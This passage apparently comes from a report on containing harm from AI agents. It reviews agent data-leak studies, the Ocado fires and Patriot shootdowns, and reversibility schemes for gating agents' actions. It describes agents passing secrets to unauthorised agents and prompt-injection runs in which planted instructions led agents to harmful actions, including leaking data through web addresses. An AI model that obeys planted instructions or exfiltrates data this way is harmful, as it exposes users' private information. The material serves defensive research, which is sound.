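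Filtering the messages themselves works better. In 120 scenarios, a prototype reduced internal leaks from 31.5% to 2.4%, while task completion fell from 78.6% to 73.9%. Such a filter has to check meaning rather than exact wording, because 82% of the detected leaks were paraphrases. For example, a simple filter that searches for a diagnostic code would miss a message saying that a patient "is being treated for diabetes".

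El Yagoubi and colleagues measured breaches of data minimisation, the principle that each party should receive only the data it needs. Many of these leaks would not count as disclosures in the ordinary sense, because the two agents worked for the same organisation and the researchers do not claim that an outsider saw the data. The breaches still matter because every extra copy can end up in a log or reach an agent that an attacker controls. The models tested, which included GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, are now old.

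It is also unclear why the leak rates differ so much between the tests. In a separate test of four software frameworks, 28–35% of messages contained leaks when nobody attacked the agents. The paper attributes the higher rate in its main results to attacks, but that rate was 69.3% without an attack and 66.3% under the strongest attacks. Differences between the sets of tasks seem a more likely explanation.

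### How the layout changes who receives a secret

With only two agents, a secret can spread to one other agent at most. *When Agents Talk, Secrets Travel* (Ogundoyin and Ikram, 2026) ran 485 of the AgentLeak scenarios in six layouts, tracking one protected piece of information in each. The added agents had no permission to receive it. The table shows how often the information reached at least one of them when nobody was attacking the system.

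| Layout | Agents | Reached an added agent |
|---|---|---|
| Coordinator and one worker | 2 | 0% |
| Coordinator and six workers | 7 | 35.3% |
| Every agent can message every other | 4 | 45.6% |
| Every agent can message every other | 7 | 44.1% |
| Every agent can message every other | 10 | 44.7% |
| Hierarchy with three levels | 7 | 49.9% |

The first layout's rate is 0% by definition because it has no added agents. Under the strongest attacks, the hierarchy's rate reached 52.2%. The share of scenarios with any unauthorised disclosure stayed between 60.6% and 62.8% in all six layouts, so the layout mainly affected who received the information. The paper also reports that the information reached a recipient without permission in 84–86% of scenarios, which is hard to reconcile with the 60.6–62.8% range.

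The number of agents made little difference. Ten agents that could all message each other leaked to newcomers about as often as four did. The choice of model mattered more. In the layouts with added agents, the leak rate was 57–66% for GPT-5-mini and 9–12% for Gemini-3.7-Flash.

The software connecting the agents also mattered. In the hierarchy, Ogundoyin and Ikram compared cases where an added agent was one step away from the source of the leak with cases where every added agent was further away. With the AutoGen framework, the rate fell from 34.0% to 2.8% when the information had to pass through an intermediary. With LangGraph, it was 55.9% without an intermediary and 60.3% with one. This is probably because AutoGen agents rewrite information as they pass it on and lose details, while LangGraph keeps earlier information in a shared record, which helps agents work together but also preserves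 their mistakes.

In conversations of up to 20 turns, about two-thirds of the first disclosures in the agents' messages, outputs and logs came within the first three turns, so a person who reads the conversation at the end would usually be too late. Turns that asked an agent to confirm something produced a disclosure 25.9% of the time, compared with less than 3% for every other type of turn. A dishonest counterparty might therefore learn a secret just by asking an agent to confirm it.

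Ogundoyin and Ikram also built a filter that considers who will receive each piece of information. Without it, 96.7% of the items that should have been protected remained accessible to someone without permission. The filter reduced this to 29.25% and preserved 94.1% of permitted disclosures. Deleting every detected sensitive item reduced exposure about as much, to 28.3%, but preserved only 20.5% of permitted disclosures. The filter's advantage is less certain than it looks because it rests on 303 permitted items from only ten scenarios. The paper also reports that 0% of permitted disclosures were preserved without any filter, which seems wrong because nothing had been removed.

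Almost all the remaining leaks (95.5%) were items the filter had failed to detect. Items with a fixed format, such as account numbers, are easier to recognise, and 23.3% of them were still exposed after filtering, compared with 55.7% of items that are sensitive because of their meaning, such as diagnoses and legal strategies. Gemini-3.7-Flash showed a similar pattern without the filter. It passed on account numbers, phone numbers and similar details in at most 3.7% of cases, but confidential strategies in 27.6% and criminal histories in 63.6%. A leaked criminal history can't be replaced the way a bank can replace an account number.

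## Robots that collided and missiles that hit allied aircraft

If a company leaks an account number, it may have time to replace it before anyone uses it. With a moving machine, there is often no time between the mistake and the harm. An exchange can also cancel a trade by writing the opposite entry, but driving a robot backwards after a crash does not repair the damage. After a collision or a fire, people can only limit further damage.

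The cancellation window for a moving machine depends on its stopping distance. A machine that travels at speed v, takes t seconds to react and then slows down at a constant rate a needs a distance of vt + v²/(2a) to stop. Doubling the speed quadruples the braking distance, v²/(2a).

Suppose two warehouse robots head straight towards each other, each at 4 metres per second. Each takes 0.1 seconds to react and then slows by 2 metres per second every second. Each robot needs 4.4 metres to stop, so together they need 8.8 metres.

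| Gap when both robots detect the danger | Speed of each robot at impact | Share of the original energy left |
|---|---|---|
| 12 m | no collision | none |
| 6 m | 2.4 m/s | 35% |
| 4 m | 3.1 m/s | 60% |
| 0.8 m or less | 4 m/s | 100% |

Robots that detect the danger at 12 metres have a cancellation window of only 0.4 seconds before they have to react. If they relied on a person who took a full second to press a stop button, they would need a gap of 16 metres. At 6 metres, nobody can prevent the crash, but braking still removes almost two-thirds of the energy, which might leave a robot dented instead of on fire.

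A missile cannot brake. If its operators can order it to abort, they have only its flight time to notice the mistake and give the order.

### The fires at Erith and Andover

On 16 July 2021, three robots collided in a warehouse in Erith, London, and started a fire. The warehouse belonged to Ocado, an online grocer whose robots drive on top of a large storage grid and pick customers' orders from it. The robots were all part of one company's automated system, not built independently, and there is no sign that AI agents were involved.

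According to London Fire Brigade's *Warehouse fire* (2021), the brigade received the emergency call at 12:42 pm and had the fire under control at 2:17 the next morning, more than 13 hours later. It sent 15 fire engines and around 100 firefighters. About 800 staff had left the building before the firefighters arrived, and nobody reported any injuries.

The damage was small for such a long fire. Ocado Group's *Statement regarding incident at Erith Customer Fulfilment Centre* (2021) says that the fire affected less than 1% of the grid and that the site was operating again on 18 July. According to the trade magazine The Grocer, Ocado cancelled thousands of orders or moved them to other sites. Erith handled around 150,000 orders a week, so a complete two-day stop would have affected about 43,000. The statement does not explain why the robots collided, so it is hard to judge whether the same thing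 could happen again.

Ocado credited its protective measures with containing the fire, many of which it had introduced after a 2019 safety review. A fire had destroyed its warehouse in Andover, in southern England, in February of that year.

The Andover fire started when an electrical fault in a charging unit, not a collision, set fire to the plastic lid of a single robot, according to RTÉ's *Ocado says Andover fire was caused by electrical fault*. Hampshire Fire and Rescue Service's *Ocado Fire Contributory Factors* (2019) reconstructs what followed, partly from Ocado's video recordings. The fire began at 1:41 am. The detection system, meant to pick up smoke in air samples, missed it, and an engineer noticed it only at 2:15. Staff tried to put it out themselves. The sprinklers came on at 2:26, but staff turned them off for five minutes, and they called the fire service only about an hour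 after the fire started.

Turning off the sprinklers was easy to reverse, and the staff turned the water back on after five minutes. But the fire grew significantly in that time, and the fire service considers this an important reason why the sprinklers failed to control it.

After that, the layout of the warehouse made the fire almost impossible to fight. It had two storage grids, each about 120 by 80 metres and 6 metres high, which Ocado had not designed for people to enter. Several hundred firefighters and support staff worked there over four days and still lost the whole building. Hampshire Fire and Rescue Service concluded in its *Presentation* (2019) that nothing it did could have changed this outcome, given the late call and the interrupted sprinklers. The service was judging its own performance, but it had tried every type of firefighting equipment it normally uses.

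The BBC's *Andover Ocado warehouse fire* reports that the fire cost Ocado £100 million and the company planned to cut 400 jobs as a result. The Grocer says Ocado lost around 10% of its capacity, and the replacement warehouse was still unfinished more than two years later.

Ocado removed the plastic lids and installed smoke detectors closer to the robots, according to InternetRetailing's *Ocado reveals robot battery charger caused Andover warehouse fire*. It also planned to put heat sensors inside the storage grid. Removing the lids addressed the way the Andover fire had started, whereas better detection helps against a fire with any cause. This mattered because the next serious fire started with a collision. Knight Capital, by contrast, had fixed only the immediate cause of its smaller loss in 2011.

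Comparing the two fires is not a clean test of the new measures, because the Erith fire broke out around midday with hundreds of people in the building, while the Andover fire started in the middle of the night. Ocado also did not say which measures stopped the Erith fire from spreading. Still, losing less than 1% of a grid instead of a whole warehouse is a large improvement, and at least some of it probably came from what Ocado learned at Andover.

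### Machines from different companies on the same street

Ocado could change all of its robots at once because it controlled the whole system. Automated machines from several companies already meet on public roads, and nobody can change all of them at once.

On 27 December 2024, a Waymo robotaxi hit a small delivery robot at an intersection in Los Angeles. TechCrunch's *A Waymo robotaxi and a Serve delivery robot collided in Los Angeles* (2024) identifies Serve Robotics as the delivery robot's operator. According to the crash report Waymo submitted to NHTSA (2025), the US road safety agency, the delivery robot was crossing against a red signal and stopped in the road. The robotaxi began to turn right, the delivery robot started moving again, and the robotaxi hit it at 4 miles per hour. Both machines were damaged, but nobody reported an injury. The robotaxi was driving itself, but Waymo's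 account does not make clear whether a person was steering the delivery robot remotely.

In the video TechCrunch describes, the delivery robot had reached the kerb and backed up a little to line up with the ramp. This movement can mean that a machine is giving way or only correcting its position. A person might have guessed which from the context, but a machine from another company may have no reliable way to distinguish the two.

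Waymo has also told NHTSA that two of its self-driving cars crashed into each other in a car park and both needed towing. Machines designed by the same company can therefore also fail to coordinate.

In *First Robotaxi Triell*, Herger (2026) describes a milder problem, a standoff between robotaxis from Waymo, Zoox and Tesla. He argues that their makers trained them to cope with the erratic behaviour of human drivers, and that other robotaxis are erratic in a different way. A standoff annoys the passengers, but stopped cars can usually still back out, whereas an aircraft cannot stop in mid-air while another machine identifies it.

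### How a missile system mistook a Tornado for a missile

During the invasion of Iraq in 2003, the US Army's Patriot air defence system shot down two allied aircraft and killed three people. No AI agents took part, since the Patriot's software was automated but worked with a human crew, and people were flying both aircraft. But the first shootdown depended on an exchange between two separately built machines, known as identification friend or foe (IFF). A ground station sends a radio signal to an approaching aircraft, and a device on board should answer automatically.

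At 2:48 am local time on 23 March (still 22 March in British records), a Royal Air Force Tornado was descending towards its base in Kuwait. A Patriot crew's radar showed it as an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radar, coming straight at them. The crew fired at the Tornado and killed both men on board. The Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR Mk4A ZG710* (2004) summarises the findings of the British board of inquiry.

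The Patriot's software classified objects by their flight path and other features, including whether they answered the IFF signal. Its criteria for anti-radiation missiles were very broad because they covered the many types available worldwide, and a descending Tornado that did not answer the signal met all of them. The board thought the criteria should have been much narrower and based on the weapons Iraq was known to have. The results of the campaign support this. *Looking Back at 20 Years of MANPRINT on Patriot* (Hawley, 2007) counts 11 engagements by US Patriot units, with nine against ballistic missiles, two against allied aircraft and none against a real anti-radiation missile.

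The Tornado's IFF had passed a check before the engines started. The board concluded that the IFF later developed a fault, most likely in its power supply, and that the crew did not know because some power failures triggered no warning in the cockpit. Crews had a procedure for flying home without a working IFF, but they could follow it only if they knew it had failed.

The Tornado should have been able to answer in two ways, with an encrypted code called Mode 4 and an unencrypted one called Mode 1. The Patriot battery was sending Mode 4 signals correctly, but nobody had loaded its Mode 1 codes. A power failure might have stopped the Tornado from answering in either mode, although the board thought the missing codes made the accident more likely.

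A missing answer was also weaker evidence of an enemy than the Patriot's criteria implied. The Defense Science Board (2005), which advises the US Department of Defense, found that Mode 4 had "performed very poorly" in the war and had already done so in many training exercises. If friendly aircraft often fail to answer, silence shows only that the exchange failed. The board could not understand why nobody had been determined enough to fix the problem.

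### One minute to decide

According to the Ministry of Defence, the Patriot crew had about a minute to decide whether to fire. Hawley, an Army Research Laboratory psychologist who worked on the Patriot for decades, says they had less than ten seconds. The two figures may measure different things. For example, the longer one could be the whole time the object was on the radar, and the shorter one the time left after the software had classified it.

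The crew could learn little in a minute. Their communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, so they had to contact their headquarters by radio through a neighbouring battery. They could not see the wider airspace picture, which might have shown them a friendly aircraft returning to base. They could trust the symbol on the screen and fire, or wait and risk being hit.

Waiting would probably have saved the Tornado. The board found that the software would likely have reclassified the aircraft as its flight path changed. But if the target had been a real missile, waiting would have used up time the crew needed to defend themselves, and that mistake could also have been fatal. The Patriot crew could therefore cause a permanent loss by firing or by waiting, unlike the agent in the earlier example, which lost little by waiting for information and could cause a permanent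 loss only by acting.

The software's error rate was low per flight but high per engagement. Coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties during the main campaign, and Patriot units engaged nine enemy ballistic missiles. Two mistaken engagements amount to one in about 20,000 flights, but 18% of the times US units fired. A system that mistook only one friendly flight in 5,000 for a missile would still produce about eight false alarms over 41,000 flights, almost as many as the nine real missiles. A crew that knew this would have good reason to doubt an alarm, even if the system was right about most flights.

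### Errors of the machine and errors of training

The Patriot's software made a classification error, but it applied the criteria people had given it. Most of the other causes lay in how the Army used the system. The British board said that crews learned "to react quickly, engage early and to trust the Patriot system". Their training covered generic threats, with too little on false alarms or the weapons Iraq actually had. The rules of engagement let them fire in self-defence at anything that met the criteria.

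Hawley (2017), in *Patriot Wars*, traces part of this trust to the system's history. The Patriot has a semi-automatic mode, where a person has to authorise each shot, and an automatic mode, where the system fires unless a person stops it. An engineer at the main contractor told Hawley that the logic of the automatic mode came from Safeguard, an earlier system for intercepting nuclear missiles at the edge of space, where there are few friendly aircraft. The Patriot had to work lower down, in crowded airspace where mistakes were much more likely.

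The Army used the automatic mode against Iraqi missiles in 1991, and its apparent success made people trust it more. Hawley mentions several anecdotal reports of near misses with friendly aircraft in that war. His 1992 paper warned about relying on the automatic mode, but he could not persuade the people who developed the system and its training. The Army instead reduced crews' training and experience. Later tests showed that the software sometimes misclassified aircraft, but the crews' training did not cover this. The Army could have learned from these near misses and test errors without anyone being harmed, but it mostly failed to do so.

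US Central Command, which ran the war, gave a simpler explanation for the loss of the Tornado. *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (American Forces Press Service, 2004) reports that the command blamed the failure of the aircraft's IFF and found no negligence by the Patriot crew. The British board named eight groups of contributory factors, and the defence minister Caplin (2004) told Parliament that "no single cause was to blame". The British account seems more useful for preventing another accident. A working IFF would have saved the Tornado, but repairing every aircraft's IFF would not have corrected the Patriot crews' excessive trust in their system.

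### The second aircraft

After a Patriot battery shot down the Tornado, commanders wanted a person to take a second look before the system fired. According to Hawley, they left the system in automatic mode but put the launchers on standby, so it could fire only after someone returned a launcher to ready status.

On 2 April, less than two weeks after the first accident, US Navy pilot Nathan White was flying an F/A-18 back to his aircraft carrier. UPI (2003) reported that in his last email home he had named avoiding Patriot missiles as one of his top concerns. Near Karbala, a Patriot battery detected what looked like a ballistic missile and informed its command centre. Seconds later, a second battery reported one too. The Washington Post's *Investigation Finds U.S. Missiles Downed Navy Jet* (2004) quotes the official summary as saying that the matching reports made everyone "increasingly confident"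 that the threat was real.

The officer in charge at the command centre ordered, "Bring your launchers to ready." Hawley believes the officer only wanted to prepare for a shot. But the batteries were in automatic mode, so with the safeguard in place, the order caused the first available launcher to fire as soon as it was ready. The officer either did not know this would happen or forgot it under pressure.

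Hawley also thinks there was no missile to shoot at, only a false radar track created by electromagnetic interference. The Patriot's newer interceptors search for a target with their own sensors as they approach, and in his account this one found White's aircraft. In its summary, Central Command instead says the batteries mistook the jet itself for a missile, but doesn't explain how.

According to MIT Technology Review, the physicist Theodore Postol has suggested that neighbouring Patriot batteries caused the interference when their radars picked up each other's signals. This hypothesis would explain why the second report was so misleading. Two batteries that disturb each other's radar can both detect a missile that does not exist, so their agreement adds very little evidence. Several AI agents built on the same language model could similarly confirm each other's mistakes.

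White saw the missiles launch and tried to evade them. They destroyed his aircraft in less than ten seconds, his father said in interviews quoted in NBC News Clone's reprinted news story *Navy jet misidentified before shootdown*. The Patriot's operators could in principle abort a missile in flight. An Army board thought they had enough evidence to do so and recommended a reprimand for the officer. Hawley considers this a judgement made with hindsight, and Central Command decided against any disciplinary action. After launch, someone would have had at most a few seconds to notice the unexpected shot, realise that the target was false and give the order to abort. There was a much better chance to prevent the death before the launchers became ready.

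Two days after the Tornado was lost, a US F-16 pilot mistakenly fired a missile at a Patriot radar that he thought had targeted his plane. The missile damaged the radar but hurt nobody.

### Restrictions and repairs

After the second shootdown, the US Air Force, which had operational control over the Patriot units, barred them from firing without its specific permission, even in self-defence. They launched no more missiles during the campaign. This prevented further accidents, but Hawley points out that there is often too little time to ask for permission when a ballistic missile is approaching. According to the Defense Science Board, before the restriction the Patriots almost certainly intercepted all nine ballistic missiles they engaged, and none of the nine caused damage or loss of life. The restriction worked partly because Iraq happened to fire no more missiles that the Patriots needed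 to stop.

The Tornado's crew had not known that their IFF was broken, so under the British recommendations every aircraft would test its IFF with a control station after take-off, and engineers would modify the Tornado so that any IFF failure triggered a warning in the cockpit. The Defense Science Board recommended protected routes for returning aircraft, better communication between air defence systems and more control for the Patriot's operators.

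The Army updated the Patriot's software and tried out a new coordination centre, which gave decision-makers more information. In a 2006 test of the changes, mistaken shots at friendly aircraft and the conditions that lead to them were still "all-too-frequent", according to Hawley. He attributes much of this to poor crew preparation. By 2017 the Army had accepted that the system could be wrong and was teaching crews to question its classifications. But it had not lengthened their training much, and similar errors still occurred in tests, especially when events departed from the script. Because nobody died in these tests, the Army could repeat them until the crews did better.

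The problem of telling friendly aircraft from missiles continued after that war. In December 2024 the US cruiser *Gettysburg* shot down a Navy F/A-18 over the Red Sea and narrowly missed another. The cruiser used a different missile system with its own human crew, so the incident does not show that the Patriot repairs failed. TWZ's *How USS Gettysburg Ended Up Shooting Down A Navy F/A-18 Super Hornet* describes a crew under stress after drones and cruise missiles attacked earlier than expected.

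## Tests of whether an AI agent's actions can be undone

After the Tornado was lost, commanders tried to ensure that a person decided before the Patriot system took an irreversible shot. Developers are now building similar checkpoints for AI agents. Their software estimates whether anyone could undo an action, then allows it, asks a person or blocks it. Several proposals borrow from databases, whose designers have dealt with half-finished work for decades.

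### Sagas

A database normally treats a group of changes as one transaction, which takes effect either completely or not at all. To guarantee this, it locks the affected records until the transaction ends. Locking records for a few milliseconds is fine, but a transaction that lasted hours would hold up other transactions that need those records. In *Sagas* (1987), Hector Garcia-Molina and Kenneth Salem proposed splitting long transactions into steps that each take effect immediately, and pairing each step with a compensating step. If the third step fails, the system runs the compensating step for the second and then the one for the first.

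Suppose a company's AI agent is organising a training day. It buys train tickets, pays a hotel's AI agent for a room with lunch, and then tries to book the trainer, who turns out to be unavailable.

| Step | Compensating step | Money back |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Buy train tickets for $400 | Cancel within 24 hours | $400 |
| 2. Pay the hotel's agent $500 for a room and lunch | Cancel and ask for a refund | $200 |
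| 3. Book the trainer | None, because the booking failed | None needed |

The refund for the second step is only partial because the hotel's agent immediately ordered $300 of food for the booking, and the supplier won't take it back. The hotel could refund the full $500, but it would then lose the $300 itself, since the compensating step can only determine who bears the loss.

The company's agent could have avoided the problem by booking the trainer first. More generally, an agent can leave the step that is hardest to undo until last. This stops working when two steps are hard to undo, for example if the trainer also demands a non-refundable deposit.

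*SagaLLM* (2025) applies sagas to teams of AI agents. Its software records which steps depend on which others and, after a failure, uses this record to determine what to compensate and in what order. However, *Robust Agent Compensation (RAC)* (2026) points out that SagaLLM relies on a language model to find the compensating steps and their inputs, which the model may get wrong. *Evidence-Guided Recovery for AI Agents with Ambiguous Tool Outcomes and Partial Execution* (2026) explains that a compensating step is itself an operation, so it needs permission and can also fail.

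SagaLLM assumes that the agent knows the whole plan, but Bhatia and Neuman (2026) point out in *Protecting the System, Stranding the User* that this is no longer true once the agent hands part of the task to another company's agent. They propose attaching the compensating step to the digital permission that the second agent receives.

Bhatia and Neuman also describe a case that no compensating step could fix. A user's agent pays a holding deposit on a flat, and the letting agency's agent then demands the user's complete bank history and biometric ID. Security software correctly stops the exchange, and the user loses the deposit. A person might have negotiated, or accepted the loss of privacy to save the money. Bhatia and Neuman argue that the software should offer the user this choice before stopping the exchange. Blocking an action is therefore not always safe, as with holding fire in the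 Patriot case.

### Five classes of action

Waghmare and Sufi published their scheme, Reversibility Classes, in November 2026. It assigns each action to one of five classes and suggests how much freedom the agent should have.

| Class | What recovery requires | Suggested policy |
|---|---|---|
| R0, no effect | Nothing | Act |
| R1, restorable | The agent can put back the exact earlier state | Act, then notify |
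| R2, compensable | A known further step gives an acceptable result at a limited cost | Ask, or stay within an approved budget |
| R3, hard to recover | A person, an outside process or unlimited effort | Ask every time |
| R4, irreversible | Nothing can recall or compensate for the effect | Never act without a person's authorisation |

An action with several effects belongs to the highest class that applies to any of them. R3 also includes changes to passwords, access rights and physical objects. In the training day example, buying the refundable train tickets would be R2, and sending the hotel a confidential list of participants would be R4.

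A company can move an action to a lower class if it records a reason. For example, editing a private file can count as R1 if the system first saves a copy. If saving fails, the edit returns to its original class. The scheme makes no such exception for disclosure that the agent intends. Unintended disclosure falls outside this rule, so if moving a meeting also sends the guests an automatic notice, the class depends on whether the agent can move the meeting back. This is debatable, since a guest may already have cancelled a flight because of the notice.

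Under the scheme, an unrecognised tool is R4 unless a trusted source has described its effects. This default seems sensible because wrongly treating a harmless tool as irreversible only leads to an unnecessary question.

### How reliable the labels are

Waghmare and Sufi used AI assistance to label 536 tools from 20 servers that follow the Model Context Protocol, a standard for connecting agents to tools. They put 333 tools in R0, 31 in R1, 18 in R2, 39 in R3 and 115 in R4. R4 contains 21% of all tools and 57% of those that change anything. These figures don't show how often agents do something irreversible, because an agent might use a search tool hundreds of times for every payment it makes.

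Sufi then reviewed 150 of the labels and gave a rating for 148. Only 75 ratings matched the original label, while 67 were higher and six were lower. Most of the disagreement was in the middle of the scale, where Sufi agreed with only 17 of 80 labels in R1, R2 and R3, compared with 58 of 68 in R0 and R4. The sample included every R1 and R2 tool, so it overstates the disagreement in the registry as a whole. If the agreement rate for each class held across all 536 tools, about 74% of the labels would match.

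Sufi moved 30 of the 31 R1 tools to a class that requires approval. This is the most worrying result, because the scheme lets agents take R1 actions without asking. Many disagreements came from different assumptions about who could carry out the recovery and whether an outsider might have seen the change.

Even a high match rate would have been weak evidence, because Sufi helped write the scheme and approved AI suggestions in batches for 139 of the tools. At least one suggestion was wrong. The AI rated a browser search tool as R0, missing an option that lets the tool write to a file.

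Tool makers can attach simpler hints to their tools, such as whether a tool only reads data. Waghmare and Sufi derived classes from these hints for 481 tools, and 118 of those classes differed from the registry's. If the hints had been used instead of the registry, agents could have used 20 tools without the approval that the registry requires, and would have needed approval for 41 tools that the registry allows without it. The hints also can't express that someone could compensate for an action. But the registry's own labels are too uncertain for the comparison to show whether the hints or the registry are right more often.

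### Replaying recorded attacks

Waghmare and Sufi also checked when different rules would have paused an agent in 2,158 recorded runs from two public benchmarks. All the runs used Claude 3.7 Sonnet, now an old model. In 949 runs, the data contained planted instructions meant to make the agent do something harmful. The attack succeeded in 47 of those runs, and the researchers could link 29 of the successful attacks to a specific action.

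| Rule | Harmful actions paused (of 29) | Approval requests in 1,209 harmless runs |
|---|---|---|
| Ask only before high-severity actions | 9 | 1,087 |
| Ask before any change | 18 | 1,895 |
| Reversibility Classes, web visits count as ordinary reading | 18 | 1,891 |
| Reversibility Classes, web visits can leak data | 29 | 1,904 |
| Reversibility Classes, every web visit is R4 | 29 | 1,911 |

The full scheme paused all 29 harmful actions, compared with 18 for a rule that asks before any change. All 11 extra cases depend on how the scheme treats web access. Opening a web page looks like reading, but an agent that has read a private message can include its contents in the web address, which sends them to whoever runs the site. Once an agent has read any data, the full scheme therefore raises the rating to R4 for every action that could send data out, unless the owner has approved the destination.

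When Waghmare and Sufi treated web visits as ordinary reading, the scheme did no better than the simpler rule, so the five classes added little in this test. The improvement came from recognising that a web request can leak data. Tracking what the agent had read also made little difference, because treating every web visit as irreversible also caught all 29 actions and required only seven more requests. A developer could probably get most of the benefit by adding web visits to the simpler rule.

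The full scheme made only nine more requests than the simpler rule in the harmless runs. Requests rose from 34 to 47 in 21 runs involving workplace chat, but fell from 28 to 24 in 40 runs of other office work. The replay cannot show how many attacks the scheme would have stopped, because a pause helps only if the person then refuses.

### When undoing erases someone else's work

In another set of experiments, Waghmare and Sufi tested whether common ways of undoing an action work. They had an agent edit a file, then tried three methods of recovery. The third, merging, compares the saved copy, the agent's version and the current file to separate the agent's edit from later ones.

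| After the agent's edit | Restore the saved copy | Restore only if nobody has edited since | Merge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody edits the file | Restores the file | Restores the file | Restores the file |
| Someone edits another paragraph | Erases their work | Changes nothing | Removes only the agent's edit |
| Someone edits the same line | Erases their work | Changes nothing | Changes nothing |

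The two cautious methods never destroyed anyone's work, but they sometimes left the agent's mistake in place for a person to sort out.

Git, the version control system that most programmers use, had similar problems. The usual command for undoing the latest saved change worked in the ordinary case, but if a colleague had saved a change after the agent, it undid the colleague's change and left the agent's in place. If the agent had saved its change during a merge of two versions of a project, the command restored the files but lost the record that the merge was under way. The registry lists saving a change in Git as R1, so this label needs an exception.

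The researchers found the clearest example in SQLite, a small database program. An agent created a table, another user added a row, and the researchers then undid the agent's action by deleting the table. The database looked as it had before the agent acted, but the other user's row was gone. A test that only compared the database with its earlier state would have counted this as a success. Developers therefore need to check both that the mistake is gone and that later legitimate work remains.

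The same action can also be recoverable in one program and not in another, so a single label for an action such as closing a browser tab is bound to be wrong for some users. When the researchers closed a tab containing unsaved text in a plain text box, reopening the tab brought the text back in Chromium and Firefox but not in Safari. Text in a rich text editor was lost in all three browsers.

Waghmare and Sufi chose these cases to test particular labels, so the results show that recovery can fail but not how often. They also made every change one at a time, so the experiments did not cover two fast agents writing to the same record at the same moment, which could easily happen.

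### Scoring plans and tasks

In *POLAR* (Kang, Cho and colleagues, 2026), people write down in advance how each tool's effects can be reversed. Before the agent acts, the software searches for a way to undo what it is about to do. Each step gets a score between 0 and 1, and a sequence gets the score of its lowest-scoring step. A plan with nine fully reversible steps and one irreversible step therefore scores 0, while an average would give it 0.9. The software blocks anything that scores below 0.8.

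Kang and colleagues tested this with six models on simulated customer service for an airline, a shop and a telecoms company. Average task scores improved in eight of the 18 combinations of model and company. On the airline tasks, where the maximum score is 1, four of the models gained 0.11 to 0.18 points, but the best model fell from 0.66 to 0.54. This may be because blocking prevents a weak model's mistakes but more often interrupts a strong model that was acting correctly. The scores measure task completion, not how much harm the software prevented.

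Zhai, Li and Wang (2026), in *Revisable by Design*, study what happens when a user changes their mind while an agent is working. They sort actions into four classes, which roughly match Waghmare and Sufi's R0, R1, R2 and R4. They then define a task's reversibility ratio:

reversibility ratio = tools that change nothing or are exactly reversible ÷ all tools available for the task

The ratio is the share of an agent's tools whose actions can be exactly undone or don't need to be, so an agent with six such tools out of eight has a ratio of 0.75. Zhai and colleagues conclude that at least the remaining share of the agent's actions, here a quarter, will be hard or impossible to undo. But this holds only if the agent uses the other two tools for at least a quarter of its actions. An agent with nine search tools and one payment tool has a ratio of 0.9, and adding ten more search tools raises it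 to 0.95 without making any payment easier to reverse. The ratio also doesn't account for the size of the payments.

Their main theoretical result is more useful. When an action conflicts with the user's new wishes, some cost is unavoidable if the action is compensable, and nobody can fully satisfy those wishes if it is irreversible. This follows directly from the definitions, but it means that a more capable agent cannot solve the problem afterwards. Developers have to provide better tools or make the agent delay steps that are hard to undo.

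Zhai and colleagues also built a method for handling such changes. Suppose a user switches from an indoor dinner to an outdoor barbecue after the agent has sent out a proposal. The method finds the earliest hard-to-undo action that conflicts with the new plan, compensates for that action and everything after it, and keeps the earlier work. They tested it and six other methods in a total of 1,008 runs with the model DeepSeek-V3. It scored 3.07 out of 5 for quality and starting from scratch scored 3.17, a difference that could easily be chance. But starting from scratch discarded 11.4 completed steps per run, compared with 0.8 for their method.

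Quality was highest, at 3.70, when every tool was reversible, and fell to 2.92 at a ratio of 0.25. But at ratios of 0.5 and 0.25, telling the agent about the new wishes without undoing anything worked at least as well. The tools were simulated, so no counterparty had acted on the first proposal.

### Penalties for closing off options

Researchers worked on a related idea in reinforcement learning, where software learns from rewards, before language model agents existed. In 2017, Eysenbach and colleagues trained software to avoid states from which it could not reliably return to the start. In *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability*, revised in 2019, Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues proposed a penalty for actions that make other states harder to reach.

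In a simplified version, suppose a robot can reach ten different arrangements of a room. One action earns a reward of 5 and makes one arrangement unreachable, while another earns 8 and makes six unreachable. If the robot loses 1 point for each arrangement it can no longer reach, the first action is worth 4 and the second 2. The robot therefore chooses the action that preserves more arrangements, without anyone having to list which ones matter.

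Later work tried to learn reversibility from experience, and Kang and colleagues mention two examples from 2021. Grinsztajn and colleagues trained a model to estimate which of two events normally comes first, since an action is probably hard to reverse if its result never comes before its starting point. Thananjeyan and colleagues trained a system to recognise when it was approaching states where recovery became risky. These methods need a lot of experience, which is a problem if each irreversible mistake costs money. It is also hard to see how a payment agent could count the states it has closed off, because they would include what its counterparty has learned and whom it has told. The newer schemes avoid this by relying on labels that people write, so people's mistakes in the labels become mistakes in the schemes.

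### Warning people about steps they cannot undo

*Task-State Governance* (Yang, Pu and colleagues, 2026) presents TaskVM, an interface for agents that operate ordinary apps by clicking and typing. TaskVM marks each step as reversible, compensatable or irreversible. Before a rollback, it previews the steps it can restore and flags those it cannot fix automatically. In automated tests, it restored the earlier state in four of six trials. Two comparison agents never did so in eight trials, because they had no restore function.

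Thirty-seven people tried both TaskVM and a chat interface. They rated their control over recovery at 5.56 out of 7 with TaskVM and 4.63 with the chat, and their trust at 5.54 and 4.36. Eleven people used rollback with TaskVM, and two did with the chat. But their interventions had succeeded by the end of the task in 18 of 35 scored attempts with each interface. The agents' actions were recordings, which made the comparison fair but meant that the study mainly measured how people felt.

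People using TaskVM overestimated their understanding of what the agent had done by 13 percentage points, compared with 26 points for people using the chat. This is some evidence against the concern that more trust without better results could make people careless, but the figures come from only 41 responses.

### The burden of approval

Asking a person before every action that is hard to undo only works if the person considers each request. Bhatia and Neuman cite research showing that people do not reliably heed browser security warnings, and worry that frequent requests will train users to approve everything. It is unclear how well this research applies to people approving agents' actions, but the number of requests in the replay gives some reason for concern. Only 119 of the 770 harmless runs that had ended successfully would have finished without an interruption under the full scheme.

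The scheme produced about 1.6 approval requests per harmless run. Someone who oversaw 200 such runs a day would get about 315 requests. If one request in 1,000 were harmful, they would see a harmful one roughly every three days, after approving about 1,000 harmless ones. By then, they probably wouldn't be reading each request carefully.

Requesting approval only before high-severity actions cut requests by 43% but missed 20 of the 29 harmful actions. Making more actions recoverable would be better in principle, but saving copies of private files before editing them removed only one of the 1,904 requests, because very few of the harmless actions were edits of this kind. Owners could approve regular recipients and destinations in advance, which should help agents that mostly deal with the same companies.

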